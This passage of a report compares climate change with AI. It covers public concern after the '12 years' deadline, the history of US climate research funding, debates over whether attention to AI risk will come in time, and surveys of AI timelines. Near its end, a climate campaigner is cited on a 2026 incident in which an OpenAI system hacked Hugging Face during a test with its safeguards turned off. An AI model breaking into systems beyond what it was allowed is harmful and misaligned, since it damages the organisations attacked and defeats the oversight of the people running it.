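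By then, school strikers had adopted the deadline as a slogan. Greta Thunberg, aged 15, began sitting outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. The first global strike, in March 2019, drew more than a million people, and organisers estimated that over seven million joined a week of protests that September.

Europeans gave climate change higher priority as the strikes spread. The share of Eurobarometer respondents naming it among the EU's two main issues was 11% in spring 2018, 16% that autumn, 22% in spring 2019 and 24% in autumn 2019. The strikes don't explain all of this rise. The first increase came after a very hot summer and before the movement was large, and worry about immigration was easing, which left more room for climate among each respondent's two answers. The pandemic then cut the combined figure for environment and climate to 20%. Part of the gain had returned by spring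 2021, when that figure was 25%.

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience in Germany*, isolated the effect of the protests more carefully. A large German survey happened to interview some people just before a protest and others just after, so the two sets of people should otherwise have been alike. Among 24,535 respondents, concern was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, and no group of respondents became less concerned. The effect of one protest is small, and many protests could add up to more, but comparing interviews held days apart can't show whether the increase lasts for months.

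American opinion barely changed. The share who were worried rose from 43% in March 2018 to 44% in 2019 and 46% in 2020, while the share expecting a serious threat in their lifetime stayed at 45%. If the "12 years" message made the danger feel nearer to Americans, it did so among those who already expected to face it in their lifetime.

Critics feared that deadlines would instead destroy trust once they passed. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, argued that a missed deadline could encourage either cynicism or desperate measures. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had already passed.

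There is little direct evidence that this reduces credibility. The best comes from weather warnings, where false alarms are frequent enough to study. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. But those residents heard repeated false alarms from the same official source, months apart, whereas few people remember who said what about 2012. Gallup recorded no loss of trust when Pachauri's date passed. The share of respondents who said the news exaggerated global warming was 42% in 2012, 41% in 2013 and 42% in 2014.

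After the 2018 report that share rose from 33% in March 2018 to 38% in 2021 and 41% in 2025, as the critics would expect. It then fell to 32% in 2026, although the slogan was no more accurate than before. Disappointment over a deadline can't explain such a quick fall, whereas a change of president fits both the rise and the fall fairly well. Any harm from the slogan may show up as resignation among supporters instead of disbelief among opponents. In May 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that about six in ten Americans doubted that countries would do enough to avoid the worst effects. The share of Democrats with this doubt had risen from 51% in 2022 to 69%. Slow progress and the return of President Trump would be enough to explain that increase, even without the slogan.

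The twelve years that some people took to be a countdown to disaster end in 2030, just over three years from now. Global emissions are nowhere near the path to a 45% cut by then, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, although the target refers to a long-term average.

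## Climate change: where the research money came from

The US government was paying scientists to measure carbon dioxide in the air by 1958, about three decades before most Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect. Some money for climate research therefore came before public concern. The people who approved it usually wanted to learn about something other than the climate.

### Money meant for other problems

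During the Cold War, the American armed forces paid for research on the oceans and atmosphere because they might have to fight there. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026) describes how some of that work proved relevant to global warming. The physicist Gilbert Plass studied how infrared rays pass through air, which mattered for heat-seeking missiles, and in the evenings he calculated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Naval officers worried about dumping radioactive waste in the deep sea, and the studies of ocean currents they funded also helped show how much carbon dioxide the sea could absorb.

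The best-known climate measurements began in the same way. In 1954 Charles David Keeling's supervisor at the California Institute of Technology asked for money to survey carbon dioxide around California. He applied to a foundation that car and oil companies had created to study smog. The application mentioned the climate, but according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), it is doubtful that this affected the decision. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was interested in isotopes in the air because of its bomb tests, then provided a contract. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research effort that governments backed partly for military reasons, paid for the instruments that Keeling installed on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa and in Antarctica. When that money ran low, a colleague gave up about $10,000 meant for his own research. By 1960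 Keeling could show that carbon dioxide was rising.

*The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist, 2009) treats Keeling's fight for continuous funding as one of the three main themes of his career. Budget cuts in the early 1960s ended his Antarctic monitoring and nearly closed the Mauna Loa station. Officials at the National Science Foundation wanted striking discoveries and told him they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely.

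Public concern about smog and dirty rivers, rather than about climate, helped fund climate research in the 1970s. After the first Earth Day in 1970, officials put carbon dioxide into a new budget category, "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change", and its funding doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. The funding levelled off once environmental concern did.

### A decision that seemed near

The first large federal programme on carbon dioxide grew out of the oil crisis. After Persian Gulf states withheld oil in 1973, the government looked for fuel at home. The American Institute of Physics' *Energy Crises and Climate Change in the 1970s* recounts that proposals to burn more domestic coal and oil alarmed some scientists. In March 1975 Michael MacCracken, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, wrote to a colleague that energy officials and utility executives wanted coal to be the country's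 main fuel for the next century, and he urged them to consider carbon dioxide.

The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s* credits that letter with helping to start the programme, which the new Department of Energy ran from 1978 to 1981. It also describes a 1977 letter to the White House budget office from James Liverman, an energy official, who argued that the government should lay the groundwork for a very large research effort because the threat could be so severe and any remedy would be enormous.

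Nobody in government expected serious harm before the next century, but the decision about coal was much closer. One administrator said the department needed data in less than a decade so that the government could decide whether to promote coal and the synthetic fuels made from it. In the talk *The Greenhouse Effect*, Black (1978), a scientist at the oil company Exxon, similarly thought there were five to ten years before hard choices about energy might become critical. Black noted that the department was asking Congress for research that would be ready in time.

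Officials who had no such decision to make were harder to interest. One scientist remembered telling an official around 1979 that warming might cause problems in fifty years, and getting the reply "Get back to me in forty-nine."

The Energy Department was spending $1.5 million a year on carbon dioxide research in 1977, and its planners wanted up to $30 million. The budget doubled three times by 1980, which would have brought it to about $12 million, though some of this was money moved from other programmes. Congress then stopped the increases to help balance the federal budget, and in 1981 the Reagan administration closed most of the programme. The uncertainty about warming, which Carter's officials had treated as a reason to do research, became a reason to stop it under Reagan. After Representative Al Gore held hearings that embarrassed the administration, the department agreed to keep paying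 for Keeling's measurements, but its work on the social and economic effects of warming ended.

### The jump around 1990

Large sums came only after the hot summer of 1988. In 1989 the government proposed a joint plan for several agencies, which became the US Global Change Research Program. Congress put it into law in 1990. The table shows the programme's budget in millions of dollars, unadjusted for inflation. The figures for 1990 to 1994 come mainly from *Our Changing Planet*, a report by the Committee on Earth Sciences that accompanied the president's budget, and from later editions by the renamed Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences. A dash marks a figure missing from the table.

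| Fiscal year | President's request | Amount provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 (narrow definition) | – | 134 |
| 1990 (narrow definition) | 191 | – |
| 1990 (broad definition) | – | 659 |
| 1991 | 1,034 | 954 |
| 1992 | 1,186 | 1,110 |
| 1993 | 1,372 | 1,326 |
| 1994 | 1,475 | – |
| 1995 | – | about 1,800 |

The apparent fivefold jump in funding between 1989 and 1990 is mostly relabelling. Pennisi reports in *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research* that NASA moved almost $500 million of its existing work into the programme. On the narrow definition, which National Academies Press reproduces, the president had requested a 42% increase. The next year's growth owed less to relabelling. Pennisi reports in *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF* that a senior National Science Foundation official said the $375 million increase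 requested for 1991 was new money. Congress provided most of it, and total funding doubled between 1990 and 1993.

Much of this money went to satellites that had many uses besides studying the climate. The Clinton White House's 2001 budget request still included $923 million for NASA's satellites, slightly more than half of the total for the programme.

### Did public concern bring the money?

Public concern explains the timing of the increase fairly well. The American Institute of Physics attributes the increase partly to the anxiety and media coverage of 1988, which forced politicians to do something visible, and partly to a general rise in science budgets. Government reports also mention the 1988 drought. But much of the preparation was done before politicians wanted something to fund, as with biodefence in 2002. A NASA committee had begun in 1983 to settle scientists' disagreements and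 draw up a common list of priorities, and Senator Joe Biden introduced a bill for a national climate research plan in 1987.

Research funding in the following years did not closely track public concern. Americans' worry about warming fell by about a third between 1991 and 1997, yet the research budget nearly doubled between 1991 and 1995. Worry then recovered, peaking in 2007, while the budget shrank. The Government Accountability Project's *President's FY 2009 climate science budget proposal remains below the 2001 level* puts the 2009 request at 18% below the 1995 peak after inflation. The National Academies Press's *U.S. Climate Change Science Program* attributes the decline after 1996 mainly to NASA's reduced spending on climate observations. By 2015 the programme was spending about $2.5 billion, only slightly more in real terms than twenty years earlier.

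Congress's attention was also brief. Climate hearings and similar activity peaked in 1989, and by the mid-1990s members introduced almost no climate bills. Funding lasted longer, perhaps because satellites take years to build and the 1990 law had set up permanent procedures. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) lists some of these procedures, including an annual budget report and a national assessment every four years.

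### Research instead of regulation

Concern also can't explain why the government responded by funding research. In 1988 scientists and environmental groups were asking governments to cut emissions, which would have meant taxing or restricting fossil fuels. President George H. W. Bush had promised serious action as a candidate, but his chief of staff opposed it, and a leaked White House memorandum recommended raising "the many uncertainties". Funding research let the administration respond without imposing costs on industry.

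Official documents come close to stating this openly. The Committee on Earth Sciences wrote that policy had to rest on adequate scientific knowledge because addressing environmental change had "formidable costs". In the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences' *Our Changing Planet*, Bush's science adviser asked in 1992 for another 24% in funding "even in a time of substantial fiscal constraints". The administration resisted limits on emissions, but its requests for climate research exceeded what Congress would fund, and for 1991, 1992 and 1993 the programme received between 3% and 8% less than the president had requested.

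The public worried about both ozone depletion and climate change, but governments responded differently. In 1987 the United States and other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers had found that they could switch profitably to other chemicals. Nobody had a cheap replacement for coal and oil, so regulating them would have been expensive, and governments funded climate research instead. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the evidence on ozone was also more dramatic, since scientists had found a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

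The main difficulty for this explanation is that President Reagan disliked environmental regulation at least as much as Bush did, yet his administration tried to cut climate research. Research may strengthen the case for regulating later, so a politician who opposes regulation has a reason to fund research only when doing nothing would look bad. Few voters would have noticed inaction in 1981, but many would have in 1989. On this reading, the two explanations work together, because public pressure made some response necessary and the cost of regulation made research the preferred one.

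Politicians who wanted to limit emissions could also end up only funding more research. President Clinton's first budget asked for 11% more for the research programme, according to the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences' *Our Changing Planet*. In 1993 he also proposed an energy tax, which passed the House but not the Senate, while research funding continued to grow.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit emissions, and instead announced a research initiative on the remaining uncertainties, but total research budgets stayed flat at best. *Wanted*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticised his administration's plan for assuming that policymakers need less uncertainty before they can act. If that assumption is wrong, research can continue for decades without bringing a decision any closer.

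### Energy research followed oil

Research on new energy sources has a different history. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, rose again after the Iranian revolution of 1979 and collapsed in 1986. US government funding for basic research on solar power, conservation and other alternatives to fossil fuels peaked in 1980 and then fell sharply. Private investment in energy research was still declining at the start of this century.

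Other countries followed a similar path. The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 in response to the oil shock, compiles its members' public spending on energy research. Energy's share of those governments' research budgets fell from more than a tenth in 1981 to about 4% in 2008, even as scientists became far more certain about warming.

The choice of projects also shows that the money was meant to secure energy supplies. In the mid-1970s the agency's members spent most of it on nuclear power. The Carter administration supported solar power but also committed to expanding coal and synthetic fuels, which release more carbon dioxide than the oil they would have replaced. When Carter put solar panels on the White House roof, he spoke of ending the country's dependence on foreign oil.

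Funding for energy research therefore followed the nearness of shortages and high prices, not the nearness of warming. Shortages and high prices coincided too often to tell from the budgets which one mattered more. Oil can't be the whole explanation, though, because American funding began to fall about five years before the oil price collapsed. Reagan had campaigned on shrinking the Energy Department and began doing so as soon as he took office.

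A later increase in funding came from an effort to revive the economy after the banking crisis. In February 2009, Congress passed a stimulus law that included about $26 billion for climate-related work. Much of it was for deployment, such as loans to young companies, and it arrived while public worry about climate change was falling. Lawmakers wanted to spend quickly, and clean energy was one area where they could.

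### Donors and the attention of 2018 to 2020

The ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks climate philanthropy, estimates that less than 2% of donations worldwide go toward reducing emissions. It estimates that foundations and individuals gave $5–9 billion for this purpose in 2019, $7.5–12.5 billion in 2021 and $9.3–15.8 billion in 2023. The ranges are wide because individuals seldom report their gifts. The totals include money for campaigning and policy work as well as research.

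Donations to address climate change rose during and after the school strikes, and were still rising in 2023, when Americans were hearing less about climate change. This fits the idea that public attention attracts funding that continues after the attention fades. However, much of the increase came from a few very rich people. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pledged $10 billion in February 2020, five months after Amazon employees walked out to demand stronger climate policies. The protests may have influenced him, but one man's decision is weak evidence about donors in general.

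Donations have occasionally rescued research that governments neglected. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* describes how Keeling's son Ralph, who had taken over one of the most famous records in science, was relying on spare funds in 2013 while he waited for an Energy Department grant. He appealed to the public for money. The next year Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave $500,000 over five years, according to Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation*.

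### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Broad public concern did not keep American climate research budgets safe in 2025. Worry about climate change had stayed near its peak since 2020, and two thirds of Americans still worried at least a fair amount in March 2026.

The Trump administration moved to cut back the research anyway. In April 2025 it dismissed the nearly 400 people writing the next national assessment, which the 1990 law requires, and ended the contract that provided much of the Global Change Research Program's staff. Its 2026 budget request would have abolished the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), closed the Mauna Loa observatory and cut NASA's earth science by about half. In December 2025 it announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which had built climate models since the 1960s.

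The president could cut the research with little political risk because few of his own supporters would be upset. Hardly any Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, though national averages don't show this, and few voters of either party named it as the country's main problem.

In January 2026 Congress passed a spending law that rejected most of the proposed cuts, although Republicans controlled both houses. Public concern about warming is unlikely to explain this, because few Republican voters shared it. The agencies facing cuts also forecast storms, launch satellites and employ people in many states, so legislators had reasons to defend them that had little to do with the climate. In 1981, Gore's hearings had likewise saved only part of the Energy Department's programme.

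Congress's vote didn't restore work that had already stopped or settle what would happen in later years. Inside Climate News' *Charles David Keeling* describes NOAA's climate research as still under threat and reports that scientists in other countries expect to rely less on the United States for carbon dioxide measurements.

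## What climate change leads people to expect for AI

People who try to predict how the public and funders will respond to advanced AI often compare it with climate change, but they reach opposite conclusions. Optimists can point out that worry about warming and budgets for studying it both grew over the decades, while pessimists can reply that voters still rank the issue near the bottom of their priorities and that governments have missed most of their climate targets. The best-known arguments about whether AI will get attention in time don't depend on climate change, and the comparison is easier to judge after looking at them.

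### The hope that attention will come in time

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, published *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, an interview with a Berkeley doctoral student who worked on AI safety, research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Gleave thought the work worthwhile but was more optimistic than many of his colleagues. Among his reasons for optimism, he gave about 40% of the weight to doubts about the arguments for catastrophe and 15–20% to people paying more attention to the problems over time. When the issues are obvious, he said, "there's going to be a huge amount of focus on them". He also described a common feeling among researchers that it was too early to start, because hundreds of times more people would naturally be working on the problem nearer the time.

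The 15–20% is a share of Gleave's reasons for optimism, not the probability that attention will arrive. His claim concerns AI researchers, not voters or funders, so it is narrower than the expectation this report tests. Researchers run into some safety problems in their ordinary work, such as the difficulty of specifying exactly what a robot should do. Gleave never mentioned climate change, so polls about warming can't refute his claim. He also didn't think people should wait. He put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without dedicated safety efforts, and at 30–40% if the field kept growing at its current pace.

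The economist Robin Hanson argues for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will later know more about how AI systems work and fail. Engineers can anticipate failures in a nuclear plant because they have a design they can check part by part, and nobody has such a design for human-level AI. He also argued that money saved now will have grown by the time people need it. Hanson said that "building up a field way in advance is crazy", and compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. He would keep perhaps 10 to 100 people thinking about the problem, and would consider setting up a system to track progress so that others would know when to join.

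This advice depends heavily on how far away the danger is. Hanson's point about saving money shows why, since at a real return of 5% a year, savings grow about 130-fold in a century but only 28% in five years, and a field could easily lose more than that by starting five years late. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century off, and Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI. He was speaking three years before the release of ChatGPT, and progress since then has made a century look much too long.

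His advice also depends on whether progress comes in a few large lumps or many small steps. Suppose human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it needs one breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, the chance is 0.5% each year and nearly 5% over the next ten. If it needs 100 steps that take two years each on average, the steps that finish early mostly offset those that finish late. The standard deviation of the arrival date falls from about 200 years to 20, and arrival within ten years becomes practically impossible. The 100 steps are only an illustration, but the resulting spread matches Hanson's remark that smooth progress might take 10% more or less time than expected. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he again argued that innovation has mostly come in small steps, and asked why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable if AI is no different.

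Smooth progress warns people only if they know how many steps remain. Hanson relied on experienced researchers to judge this. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for early warning signs, or "canaries". A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out that this works only if the canaries appear well before human-level AI.

Hanson had another reason to worry about early warnings. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that space colonisation is about to begin, and he thinks people will therefore ignore them when it really is. He expects the same for AI. There is little support for this fear in the climate record so far, since Gallup found no loss of trust when the 2012 deadline passed.

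### The fire-alarm debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that any sign will persuade everyone in time. He argued this in his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people can.

The title refers to an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that people try to appear calm because they don't want to look panicky, and each takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. An alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish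 for leaving.

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce only warning signs that people can explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion, observers could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Even insiders misjudge how close they are to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. People who wait until they feel certain will therefore not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case", a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted. Yudkowsky also predicted that institutions that ignore a danger thirty years away will handle it badly when it is five years away.

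So far he has been right that no single sign would bring general agreement that AGI is close. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, passing for human in conversation, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now managed all of them, and none produced that agreement.

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, replied that people seldom get an alarm of this kind for any danger, including fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even with a fire alarm ringing. In Grace's account, concern usually builds through conversation. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, someone goes to look, and each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next. Grace could find no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change,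 the ozone hole or COVID-19, yet many people came to worry about all three. It also isn't clear that groups react too little, since people in a group can learn from how others judge the smoke, and a person alone may panic too quickly.

The polls on climate change support Grace on how worried people become, but not on how high a priority they give the issue. Worry grew over almost three decades without any alarm, while the issue's rank among voters' priorities hardly changed. The anthrax letters came much closer to being an alarm, and a large research budget soon followed. People will probably worry about AI even without an alarm, but governments could take longer to treat it as urgent.

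Y2K is evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction about institutions. The American government started late and still had nearly all its critical systems ready in time. But nobody disputed the date of Y2K, and Yudkowsky thinks there will never be that kind of agreement about AI.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. An authority can decide in advance that a certain signal will trigger a certain response, when nobody will look frightened for proposing it. People would then have to agree only on the rule, not on how near the danger was. Hanson's tracking system is a similar idea, although he and Yudkowsky disagree sharply about how urgent the problem is. But the rule has to include the response. When warming exceeded 1.5°C in 2024, no government had to do anything differently.

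### What advocates take from climate campaigns

Some writers think AI has already reached the stage where climate change has been stuck for years. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that the public has heard the alarm about both, and that both lack political will rather than technical solutions. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who says there is now a list of about 40 measures that don't seem very hard and would probably remove much of the risk from AI. If this is right, making more people worry would achieve little on its own.

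Others see less agreement about what to do. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that some people call AI safety research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't agree on which problems matter most. Both descriptions could be accurate, since companies may know of useful precautions that they aren't taking while donors still struggle to tell which research will matter.

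*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) recommends building organisations and political relationships before anyone knows exactly which policies to ask for. Its main example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy in the United States. Many of the Act's detailed provisions came from groups that had spent years working on climate policy and getting to know politicians and their staff.

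NIAID was ready to use its new money after the anthrax letters, which supports this advice. But preparation doesn't protect a policy afterwards. Congress cut back many of the act's tax credits in 2025, after Republicans took control.

**Moving from expert lobbying to a mass movement**

People worried about AI have mostly tried to influence companies and governments from inside. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump cancelled the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. In 2023, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that AI safety advocates should copy climate activists, whose effective methods he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

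Campos and Schiff think the field's history makes this difficult. Its founders presented AI risk as a technical problem for researchers to solve, whereas climate change and animal welfare were presented early on as social problems. A member of the public can eat less meat or join a march, but can do little about an unsolved problem in computer science. AI risk therefore had low public salience until AI itself became famous, and the field came to depend on a few rich donors. They cite the financial collapse of one donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, as an example of the danger. Nuclear security groups had a similar problem when the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding them.

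The contrast with climate change is weaker than Campos and Schiff suggest. From the 1950s until 1988, climate change also concerned mainly scientists and officials, and the mass movement came much later. AI safety in 2017 may have been at the stage climate change had reached by about 1980.

Critics of a mass movement worry about losing control of its message. According to Transformer, the writer Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement would probably adopt simplistic slogans and push unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that passionate people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, and cites arguments over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts underestimate the public. She says the climate movement could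 contain many factions because they all wanted less warming. Screenwriters striking over AI clauses, neighbours opposing a data centre and researchers who fear human extinction share no comparable goal.

In *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), a climate campaigner says the movement spent years producing better graphs and rebutting deniers, hoping that people who understood the facts would demand action. It also relied on frightening messages, which the campaigner thinks led to denial and helplessness. AI safety groups may be repeating the mistake by talking mainly about bioweapons and coups when people worry more about jobs and children. *To Address AI Risks* likewise recommends hopeful messages and small early victories.

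The point about facts agrees with what Brulle and colleagues found about scientific information. The point about fear is harder to judge, because Hoel looked at the same movement and recommended panic. Alarming campaigns also don't always backfire, since the German climate protests didn't reduce concern in any group. The climate movement tried nearly every style of campaigning at once, so advocates can find support in it for almost any of them.

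The same campaigner thinks people expect too much from crises. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Pakistani floods of 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 did not bring change in proportion to the problem. The campaigner adopts the philosopher Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas at the same time. The campaigner therefore predicts that a 2026 incident, in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, will change little on its own. After the initial shock, people pointed out that the testers had deliberately switched off the system's safeguards, and news coverage turned to other subjects.

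All three disasters are examples from climate change, where acting on a crisis means changing how whole economies use energy. The biodefence research budget, however, grew without a protest movement. A movement may be necessary to pass costly rules over opposition, but research is much cheaper and has fewer opponents.

### How far the comparison holds

An AI company can train a new model in months, so the year people start paying attention matters less than how much time they then have before serious harm. AI differs from climate change in several ways that affect this time, some lengthening it and others shortening it.

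Thermometers measure warming, but there is no agreed way to measure the danger from AI. *To Address AI Risks* adds that success would also be hard to show, since it might consist of another year without a disaster. These difficulties would tend to delay attention to AI, though perhaps not by much, since even the measurable signal of warming took decades to reach most Americans. AI has an advantage in that people can try a new system themselves. Grace suggests that pointing to the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is more persuasive than saying that AI is scary, because listeners don't have to trust the speaker's judgment.

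Experts agree less about AI than about climate change. The climate campaigner says scientific consensus reassured policymakers, and that AI safety advocates may not have time to build one. In the survey Grace cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is high for such an outcome, but it still means most of those researchers thought it unlikely. Disagreement probably delays regulation, since opponents can ask for more evidence. It doesn't necessarily delay research funding, since some administrations used uncertainty about warming as a reason to fund research, while others used it as a reason to cut funding.

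Billions of people cause greenhouse gas emissions, while a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen governments control the most advanced AI, which should help action come sooner once people want it. Campos and Schiff describe how the animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira, who had little money, got companies such as Revlon to change by combining public pressure with private negotiation. This advantage may not last, however, as the climate campaigner cites AI governance researchers at GovAI who argue that controlling AI development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

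The ozone treaty also depended on profitable substitutes, and *To Address AI Risks* doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper or better than unsafe AI. It expects safety measures to cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system, but that estimate leaves out the benefits people would lose if AI developed more slowly. As the climate campaigner remarks, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, so restraint may be harder to argue for with AI than with fossil fuels.

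Industry can draw attention to a technology's risks as well as hinder action on them. For decades few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem, while the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. Their signatures helped make it a major news story, according to Campos and Schiff, so the industry brought attention to the risk sooner. But in August 2025 a group of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who don't. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US told Transformer that some AI safety advocates still see certain companies as "good guys". He thinks climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust companies in this way. Industry lobbying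 of this kind is likely to delay binding rules more than research, which governments have sometimes funded instead of regulating.

Party division could do the most lasting damage. De Simone says campaigners must avoid it "at all costs". Grace describes one way division can increase concern. Once a fear belongs to one political side, people on that side can express it without embarrassment, because only their opponents will mock them. In the climate case, division also made the issue's prospects change with each election. Division therefore tends to bring earlier attention from one party but delay action by any government that needs both parties' support. The parties did not divide over climate change at first, so early agreement about AI would not show that they will avoid dividing over it later.

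The most important difference is probably that AI changes faster than the climate, so striking events should reach the public sooner. They may also become harder to tell apart. *Warning shots* (2026) compares new AI models to racing cars passing at 150 and 400 miles an hour, which look much the same to someone standing beside the track. Even if people notice, they may have less time to respond. After James Hansen's testimony in June 1988, the first large sum of new money took a little over two years to reach American climate research, and training a new researcher usually takes several more years. The climate changed slowly enough for that delay to do little harm. If AI became dangerous three years after the public took notice, most of the people hired with the new money would still be learning the subject.

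## AI: what experiments show about nearness and worry

People who hope that attention will come in time assume that the public will worry more about advanced AI as its expected date gets closer. Researchers can test this by giving randomly assigned groups different dates and comparing their worry. Similar experiments on climate change found little effect, but most people had been hearing about warming for decades. AI is newer, so opinions about it may be easier to shift.

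### How soon people expect advanced AI

How soon people expect AI to change society depends heavily on which change they are asked about. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. Only 28% expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people, and they typically put this more than 20 years away. Major medical breakthroughs were expected by 83%, typically within six to ten years.

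More of the Swedes (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. Some of them may have thought that a machine could be dangerous without being able to do manual work such as roof repair, which could explain the apparent contradiction.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, asked national samples of Americans when AI would become sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. The median answer in 2023 was five years, much sooner than in the Swedish result, and one in five people thought some systems were sentient already. The two results don't conflict, because a system could be sentient without being very capable. But they show that a headline about when people expect "advanced AI" means little without the exact question.

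Comparisons with better-informed groups are more useful, because both groups answer the same question. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and the sample sizes come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the public with AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

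| Question | US public | Comparison group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes (Anthropic staff) | Sacher and colleagues |
| What share of your own working hours could AI cover by 2030? | 28% | 75% (Anthropic staff) | *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* |
| What share of all US working hours will generative AI assist by 2030? | 10% | 80% (AI experts) | Stanford HAI |
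| When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours? | 2037 | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |

The public and the experts in Anthropic's survey largely agreed about what AI can do now, but the public expected slower progress on every question. The forecasts for software tasks follow the same pattern. In April 2026 the best AI systems could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. The public therefore expected the length to double in about eight months, but then to take ten more years to rise from 3 hours to 8. That is only about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than a year at the earlier pace. These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps no single person held both views. Still, AI agents can already finish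 many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so the public's forecast of 2037 for 8-hour tasks looks much too late.

Anthropic's survey also suggests that Americans expect AI to become powerful sooner than they expect it to be able to do their own jobs. While 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Many workers have good reason to expect this, because one system in one laboratory could make a discovery, but replacing a plumber would take a capable robot. Over half of Anthropic's staff, who work mostly at computers, expected AI to be able to do that much of their work.

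Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The researchers think the two groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the economy. If they are right, people may come to see advanced AI as near mainly by watching it do their own work, and forecasts may matter less.

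### Jobs gone by 2026, 2030 or 2060

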